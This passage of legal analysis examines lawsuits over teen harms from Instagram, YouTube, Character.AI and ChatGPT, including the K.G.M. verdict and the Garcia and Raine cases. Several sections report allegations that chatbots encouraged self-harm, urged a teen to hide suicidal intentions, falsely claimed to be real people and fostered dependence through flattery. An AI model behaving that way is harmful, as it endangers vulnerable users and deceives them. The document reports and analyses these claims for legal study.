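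The trial lasted almost eight weeks, and the jurors gave their verdict on March 25, 2026, their ninth day of deliberations. They awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensatory damages, 70 percent from Meta and 30 percent from YouTube, according to the Daily Journal. They added $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter: $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google. Meta's total was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million.

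Those sums are trivial for either company, but the Washington Times put the number of plaintiffs in the state litigation at more than 1,600. At $6 million each, the total would be almost $10 billion. The real figure would surely be much lower, because many plaintiffs have weaker cases and lawyers pick test cases with some care. Still, the number of plaintiffs is why a small verdict matters to both sides.

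The jurors split 10 to 2 on negligent design, foreseeability and harm. A California civil verdict requires nine of twelve jurors to agree, so two more dissenters would have prevented one. The win was fairly clear, but another jury might decide differently.

### What the jury was asked

The jurors found that Meta was negligent "in the design or operation of Instagram" and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., according to Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026). The court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) has the same questions and answers. Accounts of the verdict differ on whether the jurors found negligent design or only a failure to warn, but the forms show that the finding was not limited to a failure to warn.

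Because of the word "or", a juror could have voted yes based on how Meta ran Instagram from day to day, without thinking that any particular feature was badly designed. The form has no separate questions about individual features, so it doesn't show whether the filters, the notifications or the recommendations persuaded the jury. Another company would learn from the verdict that it can be liable for how it holds children's attention, but not which feature to remove first.

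The remaining five questions are about warnings, and they come surprisingly close to section 339:

- Did the company know, or should it have known, that its platform was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
- Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realize the danger?
- Did it fail to warn adequately?
- Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have given a warning or instructions?
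- Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

The first question largely overlaps with parts (a) and (b) of the Restatement's test, which concern what the possessor should have known about the children and the danger. The second resembles part (c), on children who do not understand the risk, and the fourth resembles part (e), on reasonable care. The jurors answered yes to all five questions for both companies.

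The differences all helped K.G.M. She did not have to show that Instagram is land, that she trespassed on it, or that she misjudged the danger because of her youth. Twelve-year-old Dolores Garcia lost her case over the stack of panels on that last point. The question on the form is only whether "users" would fail to realize the danger, so a teenager's claim would not be weakened by the fact that an adult might know just as little about how a recommendation algorithm works.

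The kind of injury probably mattered even more, because section 339 covers only physical harm. K.G.M. complained mainly of anxiety, depression and a distorted view of her body, so she might well have lost under the five-part test even if a court had treated Instagram as land.

The plaintiff therefore won on ordinary negligence, including negligent failure to warn. Strict product liability had been out of the state cases since 2023, and attractive nuisance had never been part of them. A family suing a chatbot company in California would be mistaken to plead attractive nuisance as a separate claim, because it would add conditions that ordinary negligence does not impose. The old attractive nuisance cases would still be worth citing on narrower points, such as what a company should expect of children and why a ban on users under 13 does not excuse a company that knows children ignore it.

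The verdict forms included no question about whether K.G.M. had permission to use Instagram when she was nine. In a state that keeps the old visitor categories (invitee, licensee and trespasser), a company might argue that she did not, and her lawyers could then respond with attractive nuisance. The question hardly arises in California, which does not keep those categories.

The jurors also had to decide on punitive damages, which require a higher standard of proof. In *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, they found by clear and convincing evidence that Meta and Google had each acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". That goes well beyond the carelessness of typical attractive nuisance defendants like the Stanleys, who left a pool full of rainwater and did not think about it enough.

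On the same form, the jurors divided responsibility for K.G.M.'s harm between Meta and YouTube, whose shares had to total 100 percent. The form had no line for her family, Snap, TikTok, or K.G.M. herself. Meta's 70 percent and YouTube's 30 percent therefore compare the two companies' responsibility with each other, not with other possible causes of her problems.

### After the verdict

The trial court refused in June 2026 to overturn the verdict. Hollingsworth LLP, a law firm, expected appeals. The companies' best arguments are probably legal, because appellate judges are reluctant to reweigh evidence that a jury has heard. The companies can argue that Section 230 protects recommendations and notifications, as Gonzalez Rogers largely held on the product claims, so the trial should not have covered them. They can also argue that Kuhl was wrong to find a duty of care. The attractive nuisance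 cases could still give K.G.M. some help on the question of duty, as evidence that judges have long expected people to take care over dangers that children do not understand.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law, as MLex reports. The state's attorney general had complained about addictive design as well as online safety, but the claim was that Meta had misled consumers, so the state did not have to prove that Instagram had injured any particular child. The verdict therefore does little to settle whether a company owes a child a duty of care when it designs something to hold her attention.

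The federal cases have produced settlements instead of verdicts. The first test trial was due to start on June 15, 2026, with the Breathitt school district as plaintiff. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with the district, followed by Meta, according to Motley Rice, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. The firm counted 2,664 federal actions still pending that month. The next trial, on claims by state attorneys general, was scheduled for August 6, and Meta settled with the states in August. Settlements with individual teenagers followed in October.

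The companies had good reasons to settle even if they expected to win on appeal. One jury had already awarded punitive damages, and the companies presumably did not want their internal documents read aloud to another. But appeals courts will not decide the cases that settle, so one of the fullest explanations of why a company might owe a child ordinary care in designing an absorbing online service remains Kuhl's 2023 ruling, a trial court decision that does not bind other courts.

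## Garcia v. Character Technologies: a companion chatbot and a 14-year-old

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies in 2021. Its app, Character.AI, lets people chat with "Characters", companion chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. The company's own model writes the chatbots' replies, whereas most of what the children saw in the social media suits came from other users.

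Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, downloaded the app in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Judge Anne Conway set out Garcia's allegations, which no jury ever tested, when she ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025).

Sewell talked to several Characters, including one that posed as a licensed therapist, but mostly to ones from *Game of Thrones*. They told him they loved him, and some of the conversations were sexual. Garcia alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Character he felt he had fallen in love with. He spent more time alone in his room, quit the junior varsity basketball team and did worse at school. He also started paying $9.99 a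 month for the premium version, which replied faster.

Sewell's parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that Sewell had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and that its response seemed to normalize them. His parents confiscated his phone, but he found it five days later. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that he was messaging the chatbot just before he died, and that it encouraged him to "come home" to it. A jury might have disagreed about what those words meant. Garcia took them as encouragement to die, but the model may just have been continuing a romantic story.

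Garcia blamed the app's design as well as its words. The Characters stuttered, used fillers such as "Uhm", showed the dots that mean someone is typing, and often insisted that they were real people. The app did not confirm users' ages or let them report problems or exclude indecent content. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) also criticized the chatbots' memory, which she said captures a psychiatric profile of children.

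Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages twelve and up, and Sewell was a paying customer, so the company could not plausibly have called him a trespasser.

### Defects in the app and ideas within it

The defendants argued that Character.AI is a service, and that strict liability covers only products. The Restatement section that Florida follows on strict liability gives only tangible examples, such as cars and chairs. Courts also usually refuse to treat words and ideas as products. But in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver, a Florida trial judge had held that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff alleged that the app had distracted the driver, and did not object to any idea the app expressed.

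Conway drew the same line. She held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She treated the lack of age checks, the missing reporting tools and the human mannerisms as matters of design. She reasoned that although the conversations may ultimately have harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of the alleged defects.

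In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this line illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a good point about the mannerisms, because a company can't stop a chatbot from writing "Uhm" or claiming to be human without changing what it says. The Lyft case doesn't help with this, since the driver was allegedly distracted rather than persuaded. Age checks are easier to separate from expression, because they work the same way whatever the Characters say.

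Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment stops the government from requiring them. That argument is weaker now because, as the child protection group CHILD USA points out, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). But the Texas law covers pornographic websites, and most of what a companion chatbot writes is not pornography.

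### A duty of care without land

The defendants also said they owed Sewell no duty of care because they had no special relationship with him. Under Florida law, people ordinarily have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of Sewell. She argued that the company's control over an app aimed at minors was enough to create a duty, but Conway noted that she cited no authority for this.

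Conway found a duty under a more general rule from the Florida Supreme Court's *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992). Anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" must reduce the risk or make sure others are sufficiently protected from it. Florida courts call this a "zone of risk". The defendant must also be able to control the risk. Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew about the dangers, and Conway thought the defendants had created a foreseeable risk when they released the app, and that they could control it.

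Like the Nebraska turntable case, this reasoning rests on what the defendant could foresee and prevent. But an adult user could also rely on the Florida rule. It does not require proof, at the duty stage, that the user was too young to understand the danger or that the burden of a precaution would have been small compared with the risk. Those points could still matter when a jury decides whether the company took reasonable care.

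So Conway found a duty more easily than she could have under section 339. She also did not rely on Garcia's claim that the app targeted minors, the part of Garcia's argument that most resembles attractive nuisance. Garcia would have gained nothing by arguing attractive nuisance itself. She could probably have met Florida's requirement that something enticed the child, but she would also have had to persuade Conway that an app is land.

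Sewell's age mattered more to Garcia's claim under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. She alleged that Sewell, like many children his age, lacked the maturity to understand that the Character was not real, and Conway cited this allegation when she let the claim proceed. The allegation closely resembles part (c) of section 339, which requires that children fail to understand a risk because of their youth. At trial, the company could have answered that most 14-year-olds know a chatbot is not a person. A similar argument defeated the claim of the twelve-year-old in California who jumped onto the stack of panels. It would be less convincing here if the Characters kept claiming to be real.

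### Google and the other claims

Google did not run the app, so Garcia needed a separate reason to hold Google liable. Her main theory was that Google was a component manufacturer. Under Florida law, the maker of a part can be liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building the part into a defective product. Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model and that the app could not have run without Google's cloud computing hardware, and Conway thought these allegations were enough.

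Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model at Google. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing safety and fairness, after employees warned that people might read too much meaning into its words. From this and other internal research, Conway thought a jury could infer that Google knew Character.AI was defective.

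That inference is a stretch, because knowing that an earlier model had risks is different from knowing that another company's app was defective two years later. Goldman notes that Conway could not yet consider any fixes Google or Character Technologies had made in the meantime. A Google spokesman told the ABA Journal that Google never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

Goldman worries that the component theory could make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for what other companies build with it. The risk seems real if a humanlike style is the defect, since most conversational models have that style. A supplier would have a better defense if the alleged defect were the missing age check, which the app's operator controls.

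Most of Garcia's other claims survived too:

- **Failure to warn.** Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known about its dangers. The defendants said she also had to show that she monitored his use of technology or usually read warnings, but Conway found no such requirement.
- **Violation of a criminal statute.** Florida prohibits certain sexual conduct online in front of children under 16. Conway let a negligence claim based on this law continue, mainly because neither side had properly argued whether text conversations could violate it.
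- **Unjust enrichment.** Garcia alleged that the company took Sewell's subscription fees and personal data, and used the data to hold his attention so that it could collect more. Conway was not prepared to say that access to the app was adequate payment. Goldman objects that almost every business keeps customer data and uses it to encourage repeat business.

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She did not think the alleged conduct was outrageous enough to meet Florida's very demanding standard, and it was directed at Sewell, not at Garcia, who was not present. She gave Garcia a chance to gather evidence before deciding the founders' objection that a Florida court had no power over them.

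### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. They relied on the rights of the app's users, who have a right to receive speech as well as to speak. If Garcia won, they said, the company might have to withdraw or change the Characters, and users would lose access to their output. On this argument, it does not matter that a chatbot has no rights of its own.

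Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights. The U.S. Supreme Court had let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men whom the law barred from buying beer, and she thought Character Technologies was in a similar position. But the company still had to show that its chatbots' output was speech.

The defendants compared the Characters to video game characters and to people chatting on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. The ABA Journal reports that the company also cited a 1980s suit in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. Conway said the defendants had not explained how a language model's output resembles these things, or why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

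Conway drew on a concurring opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about content moderation. Barrett thought an algorithm carries out a human choice if a platform programs it to remove posts that take a particular position. She was less sure about a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets a language model decide what is hateful, because perhaps no human has chosen which message to exclude. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second example, so at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

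Conway left open whether the First Amendment protects AI output, and she could have decided the question in the company's favor after seeing more evidence. The industry group NetChoice therefore overstates the ruling when it describes it as denying that protection.

Critics still think Conway was wrong to hesitate. Goldman says stringing words together is the definition of speech, and the hard question is who is speaking. He thinks the defendants made that question harder by relying on listeners' right to receive speech, since they never had to identify the speaker, and he is uncomfortable celebrating that right when the listener was allegedly addicted to the speech. He also criticizes Conway for ignoring *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois decision that rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users. The Illinois judge thought calling Roblox addictive was just another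 way of saying it was engaging. A court that took this view of chatbots would reject much of the case against engagement-maximizing design.

The free speech group FIRE supported the company's request for an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that developers make expressive choices when they train and tune a model, and that users add their own expression when they steer the conversation. FIRE warns that if AI output is not speech, the government will have almost unlimited power to control what AI systems tell people. EFF, a digital rights group, gives the example of a ban on chatbots that criticize the administration.

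That example is persuasive, because it would be very strange if the First Amendment did not apply to such a ban. Supporters of Conway's approach can reply that a language model doesn't intend to communicate anything, an argument that Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* traces to a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. But this doesn't really answer the argument from listeners' rights, because readers can get ideas from a text whether or not its source meant anything by it.

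The critics are probably right that chatbot output is speech for at least some purposes, but this would not end a case like Garcia's. The federal judge in the social media litigation applied the First Amendment and still let families sue over weak age checks and missing warnings. A chatbot company that won on speech would have a much better defense against claims about what its Characters said than against the claim that it should have found out how old Sewell was or told his parents about the risks.

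### Section 230 and text the company's own model writes

Conway did not discuss Section 230. Garcia's position, according to the ABA Journal, was that it does not apply.

She had a good argument, because the statute covers only information provided by someone else, and anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. Character Technologies trained the model that wrote every reply to Sewell. The company could best respond that users create many of the Characters by entering a name, a description and other details, but Garcia alleged that even these custom Characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. A company might also argue that its model only rearranges text other people wrote, but a reply that nobody had written before is hard to describe as someone else's content.

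The free speech defense makes it harder for the company to rely on Section 230. If the company argues that the output expresses its own choices as a developer, it comes close to admitting that it helped create the output, which would remove its Section 230 protection. Relying on users' right to listen avoids this problem. Goldman suggests that the defendants may have chosen that approach for a similar reason, since it let them avoid saying whether they were publishers, which could matter in a defamation case.

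Courts are already hearing suits over what AI models write. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to get a suit over allegedly false statements by its AI dismissed. The ruling shows that a company cannot count on an early dismissal just because a model wrote the words. It does little to show whether a company owes a child a duty of care, because defamation has its own rules.

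### The settlement and the suits that followed

Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal the speech ruling immediately, but a court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google. Duffy reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

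No court will now decide whether the app caused Sewell's death. Proving that it did was probably the hardest part of Garcia's case. She would have had to address his diagnosed anxiety and the therapist's belief that social media was to blame, while the defendants would have had to address the messages. Other plaintiffs can still cite Conway's rulings on duty, products and speech, but these are preliminary rulings by one trial judge and do not bind other judges.

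Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case by a state. The state's attorney general alleges that the chatbot "preys upon children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends'", as quoted in Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026). This claim uses the reasoning of the child trespasser cases but relies on a consumer protection statute instead of land law. That helps the state, which can ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive practices without proving that the company owed a particular child a duty of care.

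A later, less redacted version of the complaint describes 2025 conversations in which Characters allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. The company has since added safety measures, and Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behavior. That result is weak evidence about what the Characters did in 2025, but it suggests that the company could change them, which matters when a court considers the burden of a precaution.

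Future plaintiffs may have trouble collecting money from Character Technologies. The company, which had already stopped minors from having open-ended chats, filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale in October 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Conway's ruling on Google therefore matters more in practice, because a family with a good claim against a bankrupt startup needs another defendant who can pay. State attorneys general have asked the bankruptcy judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before the company sells its data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. The chat records could also be a future plaintiff's best evidence.

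As of July 2026, courts had given no definitive guidance on whether chatbot output is speech, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The same arguments have come up in a federal court in Florida, where a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company either.

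If Florida law governs the widow's claim, the judge will have to consider the same "zone of risk" rule that Conway applied. Her case is harder than Garcia's in one respect, because another person's crime came between the chatbot and the death. It also concerns a general-purpose assistant, which people use for homework and recipes as well as company, so OpenAI can say more about its product's usefulness than the maker of a companion chatbot can.

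## Raine v. OpenAI: a general-purpose assistant and a user who broke the terms

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework. He asked about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs, and later about universities and the rules for teenage drivers. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court that August.

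The Raines' original *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims. Four allege design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The others are unfair competition, wrongful death, and a survival action, which covers what Adam suffered before he died. The Raines did not plead attractive nuisance.

A longer version, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, describes how the homework tool became a confidant. In late 2024 Adam told ChatGPT that he felt lonely and anxious, and that he felt nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more, as a kind friend might have done. The Raines allege that it went on to displace the people around him. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". They also allege that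 it later gave him dangerous information about suicide, and that it urged him to keep his intentions hidden when he wrote that he wanted someone to notice and stop him.

The Raines blame a combination of features in GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It remembered personal details by default, expressed sympathy in the first person, flattered and agreed with users, prompted them to continue, and was available at any hour. By March 2025 Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it. Most of these features have ordinary uses. Memory, for example, can save a student from explaining the same assignment twice. The Raines therefore have to show that the combination was unreasonably dangerous for a teenager in distress, and long hours of use alone do not prove that.

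ChatGPT's usefulness helps OpenAI when a court weighs the burden of a precaution, but it also makes the danger harder to see. A parent who finds a child using a homework tool has little reason to worry. The Raines' argument about a product that looked like a study aid resembles the argument about the murky water in the Missouri sewage tank.

### What OpenAI's systems recorded

OpenAI's moderation software scored Adam's messages for signs of self-harm. According to Edelson PC, it flagged 377 of them, 181 with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The chatbot's memory also recorded that Adam was 16 and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". The moderation software never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

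Few landowners in the attractive nuisance cases had nearly this much information about one child. But a software score does not prove that any employee knew about Adam, and the same software gave the last photograph he uploaded a self-harm score of zero. That failure weakens the claim that OpenAI knew how much danger he was in, but it supports the claim that its safeguards were poor. For negligence, the Raines do not have to prove that OpenAI actually knew of the danger, only that a reasonable company would have known.

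They also accuse OpenAI of weakening its rules to keep people talking. Its 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. In May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with instructions to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it moved self-harm from its list of prohibited content to a section about taking extra care.

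Edelson PC describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, which seems broader than the wording the firm quotes. The newer rules still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm, and there is a reasonable case for not abruptly ending a conversation with someone in distress. But the documents show that OpenAI expected users to talk to ChatGPT about suicide and had decided how it should respond.

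On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about helping people in crisis. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) quotes the post: "Our top priority is making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse." OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A product designed to prolong conversations would therefore push users toward the conditions in which its safeguards work worst.

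The post does not say when OpenAI learned this, and the Raines need evidence about what it should have known before April 2025. They point to test results OpenAI published that August. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on one category of self-harm requests when testers sent single messages, but 73.5 percent in longer conversations. If OpenAI could have run the longer tests before it released the model, the Raines have a good argument that it should have run them.

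### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of his chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it. Carrier Management (2025) reports two of OpenAI's main points. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, including from crisis services and people he trusted. It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used it. The amended complaint supports the second point, quoting Adam as saying he had been suicidal since he was about eleven.

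The company also said the Raines had quoted the chats selectively. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal to limit how much sensitive material became public. The family later chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. OpenAI's objection is reasonable, because excerpts can't show what thousands of messages were like overall. But a count of referrals has the same weakness, because it doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote immediately after each one, which a jury would want to know.

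The referrals are evidence for both sides, like the fence around the Missouri sewage tank. They show that OpenAI took a precaution, but also that its system repeatedly detected the danger. The Raines argue that the referrals made matters worse by giving a false impression of safety while the conversation continued.

OpenAI argued that even if a court found that ChatGPT played a part, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Radio Royal's *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible for teenager's death*. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

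### Terms of use as a "no trespassing" sign

This defense treats Adam as something like a trespasser. In land law, visitors can lose their permission by doing something the possessor has not allowed. An English judge once observed that an invitation to use the stairs does not cover sliding down the banisters. According to OpenAI, Adam needed his parents' permission to use ChatGPT and was not allowed to use it as he did.

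Attractive nuisance is meant to stop this argument from ending a child's case if the possessor had reason to expect children. OpenAI plainly had reason to expect them, since Bernard and Hendrix report that it had given its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+. Like Sewell Setzer, Adam was also a paying customer; he subscribed to ChatGPT Plus.

The requirement of parental permission is harder to dismiss, because a business can reasonably ask parents to supervise their children. But parents can't guard against a danger they don't know about, and no parent can watch a 16-year-old with a phone all the time. The Raines allege that OpenAI gave them no warning and no way to see what was happening.

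The trespasser comparison has little direct effect in California, which has abandoned the visitor categories. But OpenAI can still use the terms to argue that Adam shared the blame. In California, a plaintiff's own carelessness generally reduces the damages rather than defeating the claim. Misuse of a product can be a complete defense if the maker could not have foreseen it, but OpenAI had written instructions for exactly these conversations. California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, which makes the terms a weak basis for limiting what OpenAI owes.

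Notices sometimes protect a company. The ABA Journal describes a suit by a radio host who said ChatGPT had defamed him. OpenAI won partly because it had warned users that the output could be wrong. That warning covered the problem the radio host complained of, but a rule against discussing self-harm does not warn a teenager or his parents that he might come to depend on the product.

The terms would matter more in a state that kept the old visitor categories. A family there might need attractive nuisance to counter them, but it would be hard to show that a 16-year-old misjudged the risk because of youth, as part (c) of section 339 requires. The Raines' best argument is probably that the relevant risk was growing dependence on a machine that seemed to care, not death itself. They allege that adolescents are worse than adults at recognizing manipulation and controlling their impulses.

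### Suicide as an intervening cause

One factual problem for the Raines in proving causation is that Adam might have died anyway. Under the "substantial factor" test from K.G.M.'s case, a history of suicidal thoughts does not excuse a company that made a vulnerable person's condition worse. That history does give the company a plausible alternative explanation for his death, but once Adam disclosed it, the harm also became more foreseeable.

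The other problem is that courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause, a deliberate act that breaks the connection between the defendant's carelessness and the death. But they made exceptions. A hospital or jail with custody of someone may have to take reasonable steps to prevent suicide. A defendant may also be liable if its wrongdoing caused a mental illness that left the person unable to control the impulse.

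In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court adopted a version of the second exception. A suicide breaks the chain of causation if the defendant's negligence left the person able to understand and control what they were doing, but not if it caused an uncontrollable impulse. The court was more willing to impose liability on someone who deliberately caused serious distress. The negligence rule could be a serious obstacle for the Raines, because OpenAI could cite signs of planning as evidence that Adam was in control. But planning is weak evidence of control, since a seriously ill person can still make plans.

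OpenAI could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that church counselors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a 24-year-old man they had counseled, even if they knew about the danger. OpenAI could add that a chatbot, like the counselors, is not a hospital. But the parents in *Nally* mainly complained that the counselors had failed to get their son professional help. The Raines make that complaint and also allege that ChatGPT actively encouraged and assisted Adam. Judges are much more willing to find a duty when the defendant's own conduct created the danger.

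The slingshot case suggests another answer, because Justice Levin did not let the boy's foreseeable shot excuse the companies that sold him the slingshot. If the risk of suicide is the reason a careful company would have designed ChatGPT differently, it seems odd for a suicide to excuse OpenAI for not doing so. In attractive nuisance cases, courts also routinely hold possessors responsible for injuries that began with a child's own decision to climb or swim. But those children did not intend to hurt themselves, so the comparison is limited.

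Courts have said little about how these rules apply to chatbots. The judge in *Garcia* found a duty without requiring custody, but the case settled before a jury considered causation.

### The coordinated cases

The Raines' suit is now part of a larger proceeding. Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve California cases against OpenAI in *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until a coordination judge took over, which stopped both sides from litigating whether the complaints were legally adequate.

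Coordinating the cases reduces the risk of inconsistent rulings, which matters when courts have few appellate decisions to follow. The lawyers who requested coordination argued that the cases involved the same product and would face the same defenses. But causation differs from person to person, so even if a court ruled that OpenAI owed its users a duty, each family would still have to present its own evidence.

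The number of cases has grown quickly. Later that month, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI told readers to expect more cases and asked them to reserve judgment until the facts came out in court. By December 1 there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest, which Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October, concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

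Mathias's father blames philosophical conversations for leading his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A claim based on these conversations may be more vulnerable to a free-speech defense than one about missing parental controls, because it depends heavily on the ideas in them. According to KQED's December 2026 report, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

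### Adult plaintiffs

Many of the people suing OpenAI are adults or the families of adults. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the case of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. His parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

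Attractive nuisance offers these plaintiffs almost no help. A delusional adult may be no better at judging the danger than a small child, but section 339 protects only children, and only when they misjudge the danger because they are young. Even an adult with a clear physical injury is not covered. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He has to rely on other parts of tort law.

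The adult cases could hurt a teenager who pleaded attractive nuisance. If GPT-4o misled adults in the same way, OpenAI could argue that youth did not explain the teenager's mistake. Dolores Garcia lost on that point. Under ordinary negligence, the adult cases would help the teenager, because earlier reports of harm make later harm more foreseeable regardless of the victims' ages.

Some plaintiffs never used the product. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". His own estate is suing separately in federal court, and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop that suit. Adams's position resembles that of the boy blinded by his friend's slingshot. She accepted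 no terms of use, so OpenAI cannot say that she broke them, but her estate has to overcome the argument that her son's crime was the real cause of her death.

In another suit, a woman said her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. The order came very early in the case and did not hold OpenAI liable. It shows that OpenAI can block a particular user once it knows of a danger, which is harder when it has not identified the risk.

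### State and federal action

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, over similar safety concerns. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. They used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages, but each sued in their own state's courts. Judges in nine states may therefore reach different conclusions about much the same conduct.

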